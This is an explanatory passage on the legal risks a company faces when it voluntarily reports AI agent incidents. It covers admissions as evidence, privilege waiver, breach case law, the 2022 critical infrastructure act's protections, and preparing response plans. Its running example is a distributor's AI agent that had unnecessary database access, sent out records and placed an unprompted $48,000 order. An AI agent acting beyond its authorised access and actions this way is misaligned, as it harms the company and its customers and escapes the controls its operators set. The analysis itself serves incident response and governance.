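A voluntary report can be used against the company that files it, because American courts generally let a plaintiff introduce a company's own statements as evidence. Suppose the distributor tells CISA that its agent "had unnecessary access to the customer database". If its customers later sue and obtain the report, that sentence is close to an admission of the carelessness they have to prove.

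Reporting a near-miss carries a similar risk. If the payment system blocks an unprompted $48,000 order in March and the distributor publishes an account of it, the distributor can hardly claim in June that such an order was unforeseeable. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that courts and others will come to view cyber incidents caused by agents as foreseeable, and will expect companies that use advanced agents to have reasonable protections. Public reports would speed up this shift, even for companies that have never had an incident.

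Lawyers also worry about legal privilege, which lets a company withhold confidential legal advice and some work prepared for a lawsuit from its opponents. Privilege may protect a lawyer's assessment of who was at fault, but it doesn't protect the facts, so the distributor can't hide its agent's logs by sending them to a lawyer. If the distributor gives the assessment to a government agency, most federal appeals courts would say the distributor has lost the protection against everyone else. Banks have an exception for material they give to their regulators.

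Two data-breach cases show how companies can keep or lose this protection. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on its breach, even though the bank's lawyers had helped commission it. The bank already had a contract with the firm for similar work, and had shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. In 2015 a court let Target withhold most of the material from an investigation meant to help its lawyers, because the company had run a separate one for ordinary business purposes.

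The distributor could do something similar on a smaller scale. Its technical staff would write a short factual account for customers and agencies, covering when the agent acted, which records it sent and how the company stopped it. Its lawyers would analyse fault in a separate document shared with few people. The factual account could still hurt the distributor in court, but much of the same information would probably come out in a lawsuit anyway.

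Congress tried to reduce these fears in the 2022 act on critical infrastructure. Plaintiffs can't use a report under the act as evidence, and submitting one doesn't waive privilege. These protections also cover voluntary reports of cyber incidents, but not existing records such as logs. They may not cover a control incident that isn't also a cyber incident, such as the unprompted order. Since January 2025, CISA has invited AI developers and adopters to share incident information voluntarily. The distributor could send CISA a report, but it should first ask a lawyer which protections apply.

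Government attention is another deterrent to reporting. In *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, Dempsey describes a "whirlwind" of policy and regulation after this year's incidents, with so many lawsuits and investigations that they are hard to track. A small company might reasonably fear that reporting a minor mistake would draw it into a lawsuit or investigation.

Not reporting an incident also carries risks, especially once an agency is investigating. In 2022 a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an FTC investigation by concealing a data breach from the agency. A company may lawfully decline to report voluntarily, but it may not mislead an investigator or miss a mandatory deadline while it considers the legal consequences.

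Companies will make these decisions better if they prepare before an incident. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, writes that few organisations have updated their response plans for AI incidents, and recommends the Coalition for Secure AI's incident response framework. For the distributor, the most useful addition might be a single page listing which states its customers live in, which contracts require notice, and who may approve a voluntary report.
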